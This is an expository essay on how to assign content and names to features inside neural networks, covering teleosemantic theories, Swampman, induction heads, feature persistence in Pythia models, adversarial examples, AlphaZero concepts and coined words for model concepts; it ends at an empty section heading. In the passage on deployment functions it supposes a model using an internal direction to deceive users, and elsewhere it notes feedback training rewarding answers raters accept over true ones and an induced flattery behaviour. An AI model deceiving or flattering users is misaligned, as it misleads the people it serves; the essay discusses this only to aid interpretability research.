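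A selection history can still leave the content unclear. Frogs have cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, and this response helped their ancestors catch food. Both facts help to explain why evolution kept the cells. When a frog snaps at a plastic pellet, the cells have misrepresented it if they represent food, but not if they represent small, dark, moving things. Millikan's theory favours food, while a theory based on what the frog's visual system can detect favours the visible features. Some supporters of selection-based theories, including Daniel Dennett, accept that such a simple state has no precise content. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner argues that theories based on the past have difficulty giving states definite contents while leaving room for error, and he develops a rival theory suited to accounts of the mind as a predictor.

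### Training as selection

Several supporters of these theories allow functions that don't come from evolution. Dretske appealed to conditioning, in which an animal learns from the results of its behaviour. Justin Garson argues that selection can occur without reproduction, if a process keeps some things and discards others because of their effects. Nicholas Shea ties functions to outcomes that a system produces robustly, and lists three processes that can stabilise them: natural selection, contributing to an organism's own persistence, and learning with feedback. Network training is a plausible case of learning with feedback.

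A small example shows what training can select for. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if X results in Z, and X is there because it results in Z. Suppose a unit's activation h is always +1 or −1, and a network uses w·h to predict a target y, which is also +1 or −1. Training reduces the average of ½(y − wh)². With a learning rate η, each step changes the weight w by

Δw = η · average of (y − wh)h = η · (average of yh − w),

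since h² is always 1. If h and y agree on 90% of the training passages, the average of yh is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and w rises from 0 to 0.8. If they agree on only half the passages, the average is 0 and w stays at 0. So the network relies on the unit because the unit's activity helped to predict the target, as Wright's formula requires.

Wright's formula is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go, the formula implies that his grip has the function of letting the current through. Similarly, if a unit in a network is inactive on every input, the error produces no gradient to change it, so its inactivity helps to explain why it stays inactive. Wright later required the effect to be a benefit. In training, the obvious benefit is a lower loss, and a permanently inactive unit doesn't lower it.

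The equation also shows why a training history may not settle which label is right, since it contains only h and y. If every legal passage in the training data was formal and every formal passage was legal, w would reach the same value whether h tracked law or formality. An interpreter therefore can't choose between "legal text" and "formal text" just by pointing out that training selected the direction. The frog's problem is similar, so this ambiguity isn't a special reason to deny content to artificial systems.

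### Functions that concern only words

Even if training gives a state a function, that function might concern only language. The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks what a part of a system represents depends on what the whole system is for. A model trained only to predict text needs information about words, so it may represent the word "skin" but not skin itself. A chatbot built for medical triage must work out what is wrong with a patient, so it could represent skin and rashes. For Butlin, using a text predictor to answer medical questions doesn't give it a medical function, because that use didn't shape the model.

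Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more optimistic about language models. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. Developers often train a model further by having people rank its answers, training a second model to predict the rankings, and then favouring answers that the second model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if the raters reward truthfulness, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false statement counts as a failure. Examples in a prompt can also set a temporary standard that depends on the world, such as matching colour names to the correct colour codes.

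The arrangement of colour words in some language models closely matches the arrangement of colours, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such matches are too easy to find to determine what a representation stands for without the right causes and history.

Human feedback may not provide quite the history they need. In the equation above, y would be the rater's verdict, not the truth. If most raters believed that astronauts could see the Great Wall from the Moon, training would reward that answer. The function could therefore be to produce statements that raters accept. Tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must run correctly, depend less on anyone's opinion, but they cover only some of what a model represents.

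A model may have learned a direction before it was trained on human feedback. Some philosophers hold that a trait's function depends on recent selection, so penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight. On this view, training on feedback could give the direction a new function if the direction helped produce answers that raters preferred and training kept it for that reason. Researchers could look for this by comparing the direction's effects before and after that training.

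### Swampman and weights without a history

The best-known objection to theories based on history comes from a thought experiment Donald Davidson published in 1987. A chance collision of particles produces Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman would talk like Davidson and fool his friends, but evolution never selected his parts and he has never learned anything. On a teleological theory, his brain states have no content in the usual sense, which many people find hard to believe.

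One reply is that our intuitions about a case as strange as Swampman are unreliable. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard producing a replica of his old car, except that the needle of the fuel gauge doesn't respond to the fuel. We might call the gauge broken even though nobody designed it to measure anything. Millikan and Karen Neander instead compare content with water. A liquid that looked like water but had a different composition wouldn't be water, and similarly, something that looked like a belief might not be one if it had the wrong history. On this view, we should choose the theory that best explains real creatures and accept what it implies about Swampman.

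A random number generator could in principle produce the exact weights of a trained model, though even for a network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, the chance is one in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. If it happened, every probe, ablation and patch would give the same result on both networks. Under a selection-based theory, however, only the trained network's states would have content, so only its wrong responses would count as mistakes. Researchers are much more likely to meet networks with mixed histories. The table shows what the theory implies about a "legal text" direction in each case.

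| Weights | Origin of the direction | Does it represent legal text? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from a trained network | Training kept it in the original | Yes, if it did in the original |
| Average of two trained networks | Training kept it in one or both of them | Yes, if later layers still use it in the same way |
| Edited by hand | A researcher put it there | Not because of training, but perhaps because of the researcher's intention |
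| Produced at random | Chance | No, until some process keeps it because of what it does |

Copying is the easiest case because a copied network owes its structure to the original's training. Swampman differs, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that no machine copied him from Davidson. Merging is harder because averaging two sets of weights can create a direction that neither network had and that no process has selected yet. But if an engineer tries fifty mixtures and keeps the one that handles contracts best, the engineer has selected that mixture for how it handles contracts.

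The random case is also less far-fetched than Swampman, because training usually starts from random weights. A direction that happens to respond to legal text before the first training step has no function, just as a new mutation has none. It gains one if training keeps or strengthens the direction because it helps. On a theory of this kind, a direction's function therefore depends on why it is still there, regardless of when it first appeared.

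*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that content depends on a system's present purpose instead of its training. A system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and a component has one if it contributes to this in a particular way. A component can have a deployment function even if nobody knows about the component. For example, the Romans made concrete that lasts in seawater without knowing that minerals inside it form plates that resist fracture, but the minerals still have the function of forming those plates. This is a reply to the philosopher C. Hurshman, who argues that engineers' intentions can't give functions to parts whose workings they don't understand.

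Deployment functions apply in the same way to all four rows of the table, and they fit researchers' interest in how models perform the tasks people now give them. But on this proposal, the same weights could represent different things for different users. The proposal also doesn't account well for unwanted behaviour. Suppose a direction tracks whether a user can be misled, and the model uses it only to deceive people. Nobody deployed the model to deceive people, so the direction contributes to no deployment function, but a safety researcher would want to label it. A selection-based theory could give the direction content if training had accidentally rewarded the deception.

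### Whether artefacts can form real kinds

The worry about kinds would remain even if everyone agreed on what a network's representations stand for. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, traces the case against artefact kinds back to Aristotle. Laws of nature govern how a mammoth comes into existence, lives and dies, but a chair is a chair only because of what people intend it for. Chairs can also be made of different materials, and it is hard to say when an artefact survives repair. The only strict rule seems to be that an artefact must keep exactly the same parts, and by that rule each training step would produce a new network.

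E. J. Lowe argued that machines such as clocks and engines differ from chairs because engineering principles govern how their parts work together, much as biological principles do in an organism. A neural network is more like an engine than a chair, since its parts interact in regular ways that researchers can study.

Crawford Elder defended "copied kinds". People make new screwdrivers by copying earlier ones that worked, so a certain shape stays paired with a certain use. Copying also explains why screwdrivers made in different factories have so much in common. Amie Thomasson accepts that artefact kinds depend on their makers' intentions but denies that this makes them less real. She thinks it only gives makers special knowledge of them, because people who set out to make chairs can't be completely wrong about what a chair is.

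Thomasson's point applies poorly to the inside of a network. Engineers choose its layers and its loss, but they don't decide which directions training will produce, and they can be completely wrong about what a direction does. In this respect, directions are more like things scientists discover than like chairs. Khalidi's reply fits them better. He points out that synthetic chemicals and genetically modified organisms exist only because of human activity, but their properties don't depend on what anyone thinks of them. A plastic melts at a certain temperature, whatever its inventor intended. He judges a category by whether its properties cause others in a recurring pattern.

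Building on work by Carrara and Vermaas, Ferrario classifies whole AI systems by their technical function, such as predicting credit risk. Two systems of the same kind count as the same system if they meet the same standards of trustworthiness to a compatible degree. A system can therefore remain the same system after retraining. But two credit-risk systems that are the same by this standard could have no internal states in common, so an interpreter can't infer what kinds of directions a network contains from the kind of system it is.

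### What could hold an artificial cluster together

The mechanism that Boyd's property-cluster account requires doesn't have to be biological. For the states of trained networks, there are at least four candidates.

Training data may cause the same properties to occur together in different networks. If contracts in the training text nearly always name parties, set out duties and end with signatures, networks that predict this text well are likely to develop states that link these features. The architecture may also contribute, because a shared layout can make some calculations easier than others. The loss function favors certain solutions, and developers copy weights, either exactly or as a starting point for further training.

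Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one factor at a time, for example by training a different architecture on the same text, or the same architecture on text without contracts. If the cluster still appears after the first change but not the second, the data are the better explanation. Copying a model makes a category look more reliable than it is. Ten thousand copies of one model all have the same directions, so they count as a single network in the recurrence test.

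### Induction heads

Induction heads are probably the clearest example of an artificial kind inside language models. They are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a text mentions "Zelda Okafor" and later "Zelda" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor". In the simplest version, this takes two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it. The position of "Okafor" now carries the information that "Zelda" preceded it.
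2. At the second "Zelda", the induction head looks for positions that "Zelda" preceded. It finds "Okafor" and copies it into the prediction.

Researchers usually identify these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. Random tokens have no meaning, so the model can predict the second copy only by using the first.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that induction heads appeared in transformers of many sizes, which is good evidence of recurrence. The heads usually formed in a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. The researchers tested the mechanism by changing the architecture so that a head had direct access to the previous token. Models with only one layer, which normally don't form induction heads, then improved in the same way, and deeper models did so earlier.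 Removing the heads from small models made them worse at using earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

The training data also play a part, because ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so copying lowers the loss. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Aoyama and colleagues that predicts when induction heads will form. No one has to design the heads or transfer them from one model to another.

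The transfer test gives a mixed result. Induction heads that researchers find using random tokens also copy names in ordinary text, and some match passages that are similar but not identical. In 2025, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which encode the task that a set of examples illustrates. In the 12 models they studied, learning from a few examples in the prompt depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in the larger ones. "Induction head" is therefore projectible for copying repeated text, but much less so for learning new tasks from examples.

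Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training. This weakens the case for a sharply separate cluster, although Khalidi's account allows kinds with vague boundaries. A head's classification may depend on when in training a researcher examines it.

Induction heads are a plausible kind of mechanism, but identifying such a kind tells us little about what a network's representations stand for. An induction head copies "Okafor", "plaintiff" or a meaningless string in the same way, so it doesn't stand for any of them. A researcher who wants to label a direction "legal text" still needs evidence about that direction.

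### The life history of features

Stecher and colleagues asked whether features that persist through training matter more than features that look similar at the end. They studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven points in training, including the random starting weights. At each point, they trained separate sparse autoencoders on four of each model's layers. They matched features between successive points by correlating their activations on 20,000 tokens, and accepted matches with a correlation of at least 0.5.

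They called a feature a persistent carrier if it remained stable in at least four of the six snapshots taken after training began. The smaller model had 51 and the larger had 49. To measure their importance, they removed all of them at once, across all four layers, and recorded how much the model's prediction loss rose. They did the same with two comparison groups of about equal size, chosen using a hierarchy in which one feature is above another if its active tokens include the other's. One group contained less persistent features from the same layers and hierarchy level as the carriers. The other contained "leaf" features, which have no features below them and are generally narrow.

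The table shows the rise in loss in nats, with 95% confidence intervals. A rise of 0.90 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of e⁰·⁹⁰, or about 2.5, on a typical token.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
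| Leaf | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for persistent and less persistent features overlap, so the difference of 0.33 nats is uncertain. The larger model gives much better evidence that persistent features matter more. But removing leaf features from that model increases the loss more than removing the less persistent ones, so a high position in the hierarchy doesn't by itself make a feature important. Stecher and colleagues also report that removing persistent features from the smaller model increases the loss about 91 times as much as removing leaf features. That ratio means little because the increase from removing leaf features is indistinguishable from zero.

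The importance of persistent features appeared only when the researchers removed them together. When they removed features one at a time, the damage didn't depend on the feature's place in the hierarchy. An interpreter who tests only single features could therefore miss what a group does.

A language model labeled 32 of the smaller model's 51 persistent features with medium or high confidence, including some as legal boilerplate. Removing all 32 together raised the loss by only 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17), while removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55). Those 19 responded mostly to things like broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Being persistent and easy to name was therefore not a sign that the model relied on a feature much, although the test averaged over general text, and a legal feature might still matter on contracts.

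Most of the persistent features appeared early. In the smaller model, 37 of the 51 were present after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the model still predicted text badly. Roughly a third were weakly active before training began, so training seems to have amplified some patterns that the random weights happened to produce. Features that responded to a wide range of text were far more likely to last. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter.

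Stecher and colleagues interpret this as selection followed by calibration. What a feature responds to settles early, while its direction keeps changing. When they reset the persistent features in the fully trained models to their directions from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger. Removing the features raised the loss slightly less in both models, so an outdated direction seems to be at least as harmful as none.

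This fits the idea that training keeps features because of their effects, but it doesn't show what they were selected for. A broad feature may survive because it is active on many tokens and so receives many updates, whatever its content. Some features may also seem to disappear only because the autoencoders were undertrained. Each was trained on at most about 256,000 activations, and Ghosh and colleagues found that even dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens shared few features with much better-trained ones. But when Stecher and colleagues repeated the study with other random starting points and with more training for the autoencoders, the number of persistent features changed by at most 12%, and the gap in the larger model remained.

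The early predictions also work better for groups than for individual features. A classifier that used only activity at step 1,000 ranked a future persistent feature above another feature about 80% of the time, but only 4 of its 37 best candidates in the smaller model were correct.

Recurrence and transfer give some support for treating "persistent feature" as a kind. Persistent features mattered more than less persistent ones in both models, though the evidence is secure only for the larger model. But both models belong to the same family and were trained on the same text, and in the smaller model almost all of the effect came from one subgroup. "Feature for broken or partial characters" may be the more useful category, with persistence only a rough sign of it.

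### Kinds that are brief, designed or borrowed

Developers retrain and replace models often, so a category inside one may last only a few months, but it can still be a kind. Oganesson is an element even though physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each of which lasted around a thousandth of a second. A short life does limit how long a label stays reliable. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's overall loss kept improving. Anyone who had labelled that layer at step 80,000 would have needed to start again, and could not have known this from the loss.

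A direction exists because of the network's designers, but the effect of ablating it doesn't depend on what designers or researchers believe. The objection that designers create these categories confuses these two kinds of dependence. The objection is stronger when the researcher's own choices, such as the size of a dictionary or the threshold for a match, determine the category, because the category may then depend on the method as well as on the network.

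Another difficulty is that language models learn from text rather than from contact with the things it describes. In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages from statistical patterns alone. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the islanders. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that training text connects a language model to things indirectly, in the same way that people learn about much of the world from others. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it because what we have read and heard goes back to people who have.

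Grindrod (2024) suggests asking about language models' words directly, using theories of linguistic meaning instead of theories of mental content. He applies Gareth Evans's account of how communities use names and Millikan's theory of language. Even if a model's words have meaning because it takes part in human language, an interpreter still has to find out what a particular direction represents.

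Borrowing from text is also a problem for anyone hoping to discover natural kinds by looking inside a network. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, make a similar objection to Peter Gärdenfors's theory of human concepts. Gärdenfors holds that natural concepts occupy convex regions of a similarity space, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. He argues that evolution ties these regions to the world, because concepts that worked badly would have harmed our ancestors. Scholz and Vosgerau reply that the evolutionary argument shows only that our concepts are useful, and that the theory can't distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones.

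If evolution can't guarantee that a concept matches a division in the world, a network isn't specially defective because it didn't evolve. But a low training loss doesn't guarantee a match either. A model trained on many fantasy novels could have as compact a cluster for wizards as for metals. Similarly, if several networks were trained only on books that class whales as fish, a cluster containing both whales and cod might recur in all of them, even though whales have lungs and cod have gills.

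## Naming features that match no human concept

Sometimes no familiar name fits a dictionary feature. An interpreter may try "legal text", "formal text" and twenty other labels, and find that each has low precision or low recall. By contrast, a cluster that groups whales with cod has a familiar name, "fish", even though whales are not fish.

When a feature seems to match no human concept, the reason is usually ordinary. The feature may combine several concepts, cover only one stretch of a curve, or have no counterpart when training is repeated with a new seed. The interpreter's list of concepts may also lack the right word, as the list used in network dissection lacked some colours and textures. If none of these explanations holds, the network may be responding to something that people have no word for or can't perceive.

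### Useful patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people don't notice, but a classifier gets it wrong. In one well-known case, a classifier that had recognised a panda labelled the altered picture a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that such errors often come from patterns that help to classify images, whereas many researchers had seen them as flaws that better training would remove.

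By a feature they mean any function f that turns an image x into a number, so here the word refers to something in the input and not to a part of the network. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they define

usefulness = average of y·f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ)

where δ can be any change of a permitted small size. Take two invented features that always equal +1 or −1 on unaltered images. One depends on the shape of an animal's ears and matches y on 95% of images, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A permitted change can shift it by at most 0.1, which leaves 0.8. The other adds up faint differences across thousands of pixels. It matches y on 80% of images, for a usefulness of 0.6, but tiny changes to every pixel can together shift it by 2, and 0.6 − 2 = −1.4. This second feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness,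 so it gives a classifier no reason to avoid such features.

To find out whether real images contain them, the researchers did the following:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. They chose a target class for each training image, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and changed the pixels slightly until the classifier gave that answer.
3. They relabelled the altered picture with the target class. To a person, it was still a dog, now with the wrong label.
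4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and on a restricted version of the larger collection ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
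| Altered, with a target class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative because if every dog gets the label "cat", a classifier that learns from visible features will call dogs cats in the test and be wrong almost every time. The new classifier was right on CIFAR-10 far more often than the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have learned from the patterns that the alterations added.

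Critics proposed other explanations. Gabriel Goh found that pictures with random target classes can also carry a trace of visible features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the experiment with fixed target classes rules this explanation out, because its visible features point to the wrong class. Eric Wallace suggested that the new classifier was only copying what the first one had learned. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but answered that copying can help on new images only if the copied features are useful. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. They don't fool other networks, and a new classifier can't learn from them. Some adversarial examples are therefore plain errors, as Engstrom and colleagues agree. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead proposes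 that overlapping directions explain adversarial examples. If that is right for a given network, some apparently nameless features could be interference between features with ordinary names.

Non-robust features do fairly well on two of the tests for natural kinds. What a classifier learns from them transfers to new images, and they seem to recur in different networks. Of five network designs, the ones that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network, which suggests that they and the original network rely on similar patterns.

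Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An interpreter could train a different model instead. The researchers built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a classifier trained to withstand altered inputs, and ordinary training on this set produced a more robust classifier. But labels for the new classifier don't describe the original one.

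### Noise, real patterns or artefacts

A pattern can help to classify new images without being a property of the things in them. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, considers three readings of non-robust features. They could be noise, meaning accidents of the training set. They could be real patterns that people can't perceive, like the colour differences in plumage that many birds see and we don't. Or they could be artefacts, which here means regular by-products of processing, such as lens flare in a photograph, rather than manufactured objects.

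The relabelling experiment is good evidence that the features it used aren't noise, because accidents of one training set shouldn't help with new images. It doesn't show whether those features are real patterns or artefacts, since artefacts also support predictions. Lens flare, for example, is a good sign of a bright light near the edge of the picture, although nothing in the scene looks like the flare.

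The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from 0 to 1, the sum overshoots beside the jump and reaches about 1.09. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal. It could help an engineer time heartbeats but could distort measurements of their voltage.

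People's inability to perceive a pattern is not enough reason to dismiss it. Quine thought that some similarities strike us as natural because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust categories like "green", but no reason to think that other categories can't be projectible. Quine himself expected maturing sciences to gradually rely less on our sense of similarity. The boundary of what people can perceive also isn't sharp. When Zhou and Firestone showed people images designed to fool classifiers, many of which look like nonsense, people guessed the classifiers' labels well above chance.

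Buckner therefore calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning, an account of which designs and settings produce which by-products. Researchers already know the cause of one artefact, a faint checkerboard that some image generators used to leave in their pictures. An operation spread values unevenly over overlapping patches of pixels, and changing it removed the pattern. Without a theory, a researcher can look for the same pattern with several very different methods, since an artefact of one method is unlikely to appear in all of them. But it is hard to know how different the methods must be. Agreement among five image classifiers is weaker evidence than it seems if they all share the operation that produces the artefact.

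If a direction responds to a real pattern in photographs of dogs, its label should describe something about the photographs. If it responds to an artefact, the label should also mention the process that produced it, as "overshoot beside a jump" does. An interpreter who can't tell which it is should say so, rather than label the direction "dog" just because it helps to recognise dogs.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

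People may be able to learn some patterns they don't currently use. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. If z⁺ and z⁻ are a layer's activations at the same depth in a preferred and a rejected line, they looked for the direction v with the smallest total of absolute entries for which

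v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every depth. For a concept that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed. This gave many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two ways.

- **Can another network learn it?** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and tested it on new ones. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
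- **Is it new?** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce v better than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidate concepts would survive both filters. The second filter uses AlphaZero's activations even for the human games, so it can't show that no player has ever thought of a concept.

Four leading grandmasters then took part in a study, each working on three or four concepts. For each concept, they chose moves in four positions, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those positions, and then chose moves in four new ones. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

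| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, but the fourth got only one more position right. The two sets of positions may have differed in difficulty. Schut and colleagues don't describe a control group of players who studied random AlphaZero games, although they had used that control for the network, so the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts.

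In one successful case, the concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square where most players would have put it immediately. The pawn move left a weakness that later made a queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four positions to solving two of four. Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later position.

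The researchers related the first concept to familiar ones, such as gaining space, by comparing directions. Much of what was new seems to lie in how AlphaZero combines and ranks ideas that players already have. If so, a long description in ordinary chess terms might capture the concept. The grandmasters didn't need a description or a name because they learned from examples.

### Training a model on a new word

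Listing examples is a slow way to refer to a feature. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words, both for human concepts that a model should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. They accept that ordinary language could probably describe any concept at length, but long descriptions make it hard to talk about related concepts. For example, it would be hard to talk about houseboats if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one.

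A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else. To teach a model a new word, the researchers add a token w with an embedding E_w of its own. They collect prompts x that contain the word, each with a response y⁺ that fits the concept and a response y⁻ that doesn't. Training then changes only E_w, to minimise

average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where the loss L falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before on any prompt without the new word.

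In one test, a new word stood for variety. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's Gemma model nearly always chose 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen target in 100 guesses. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more. Another word stood for "good" as measured by the scores Gemma gave its own responses. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. The researchers had noticed that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, and the word reproduced this pattern even though its negation was never used in training. The effect on scores was modest, with answers to "extremely good" prompts averaging 3.8 out of 5 and answers to "extremely not good" prompts averaging 3.2.

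Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a small Gemma model. They trained words for seven simple concepts and measured how much of the gap each word closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score).

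In one case, the model's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples of single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, shortening the model's answers to about two sentences.

They also asked the model what each word meant, although it had never trained on definitions. To check an answer, they replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description or a synonym it had generated.

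| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked almost as well as the words, but not for the frequent use of "like". An inaccurate description can still work. The model described its wrong answers as incomplete and incoherent, which isn't what "wrong" means, yet this description produced more wrong answers than the word did.

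The model suggested a stranger synonym, "lack", for the single-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An interpreter who read "lack" as ordinary English in a model's account of itself would misunderstand the account.

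These experiments mostly began with concepts that people already had, such as flattery. They show that a new word can convey a concept to a model, but are weaker evidence that a new word can name a concept discovered inside the model. To name a dictionary feature, an interpreter could train a word on pairs of responses, one with high activation of the feature and one with low. The trained word might still work without using the feature, so the interpreter should ablate the feature and check that the word loses its effect. The word's embedding should also stay within the usual range. The researchers found that training could make embeddings unusually large, and in some runs they added a penalty to prevent this.

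### Choosing a form of label

Before naming a feature, an interpreter should check that it reappears when the network is retrained with a new random seed and that ablating it has a specific effect. A feature that fails either check needs only an identification number. If it passes both, the interpreter can then choose the familiar word that fits best and sort the cases where the feature and the word don't match.

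Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, and 550 of them belong to apologies. The label "apology" then has a precision of only 0.55. If another 350 belong to refunds and other offers to make amends, the label "apology or offer to make amends" raises the precision to 0.90 without requiring a new word. The interpreter should still test the longer label on new passages.

If no short condition covers the exceptions, the interpreter can use the teaching test from the chess study. One group of people studies passages marked with the feature's real activity, and a control group studies the same passages with the marks shuffled. Both groups then predict the feature's activity on new passages. If the first group is right 80% of the time and the control group 55%, people can learn the category from examples, and a new word for it would have a usable meaning. If both groups stay at 55%, a new word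 would refer to something its users can't recognise. In that case, describing what activates the feature, as far as anyone knows, and what happens without it is more honest than coining a word.

| Form of label | When to use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified human word | A short condition covers most exceptions | Readers may forget the condition and remember only the familiar word |
| New word | People can learn it from examples and will need it often | Everyone has to learn it, and researchers have to test it again on each new model |
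| Description of causes and effects | People can't learn the category, or it matters in only one investigation | It is long, hard to combine with other terms, and a poor guide to untested cases |

### Whether a new name hides ignorance

A coined word can be as empty as the "dormitive virtue" that a candidate doctor in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* uses to explain why opium makes people sleep. If an interpreter calls a feature "blen" and reports that the model refused a request because blen was active, a reader learns nothing without knowing what else blen does. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. Buckner worries that if people can never grasp a feature, explanations that mention it may never give them the sense of understanding that some philosophers consider essential to explanation.

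The reply is that familiar words hide ignorance better than new ones do. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity matched the sentiment of film reviews fairly well, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the machine's version its own name, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't yet found. This seems right about the risk of familiar words, but it doesn't make a new word informative. A new word is useful in an explanation when it supports predictions that researchers can check, such as which requests the model would stop refusing if they ablated the feature.

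Scientists have often named things before they understood them. *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (Votsis, 2025) compares two planets that astronomers proposed to explain irregular orbits. Neptune, proposed to explain the orbit of Uranus, turned out to exist, but Vulcan, proposed to explain the orbit of Mercury, did not. General relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. Both names were reasonable at first because each came with a claim that observations could refute.

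Findings can remain useful after researchers abandon the term used to describe them. Physicists once explained heat by a substance called caloric. They later rejected caloric but kept some of the relations it had helped to describe, such as the expansion of bodies when heated. An interpreter who coins a word for a feature should therefore record the feature's measured causes and effects separately from the word, so that other researchers can still use the measurements if the word turns out to name nothing.

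## A worked case: emotion labels in Claude Sonnet 4.5

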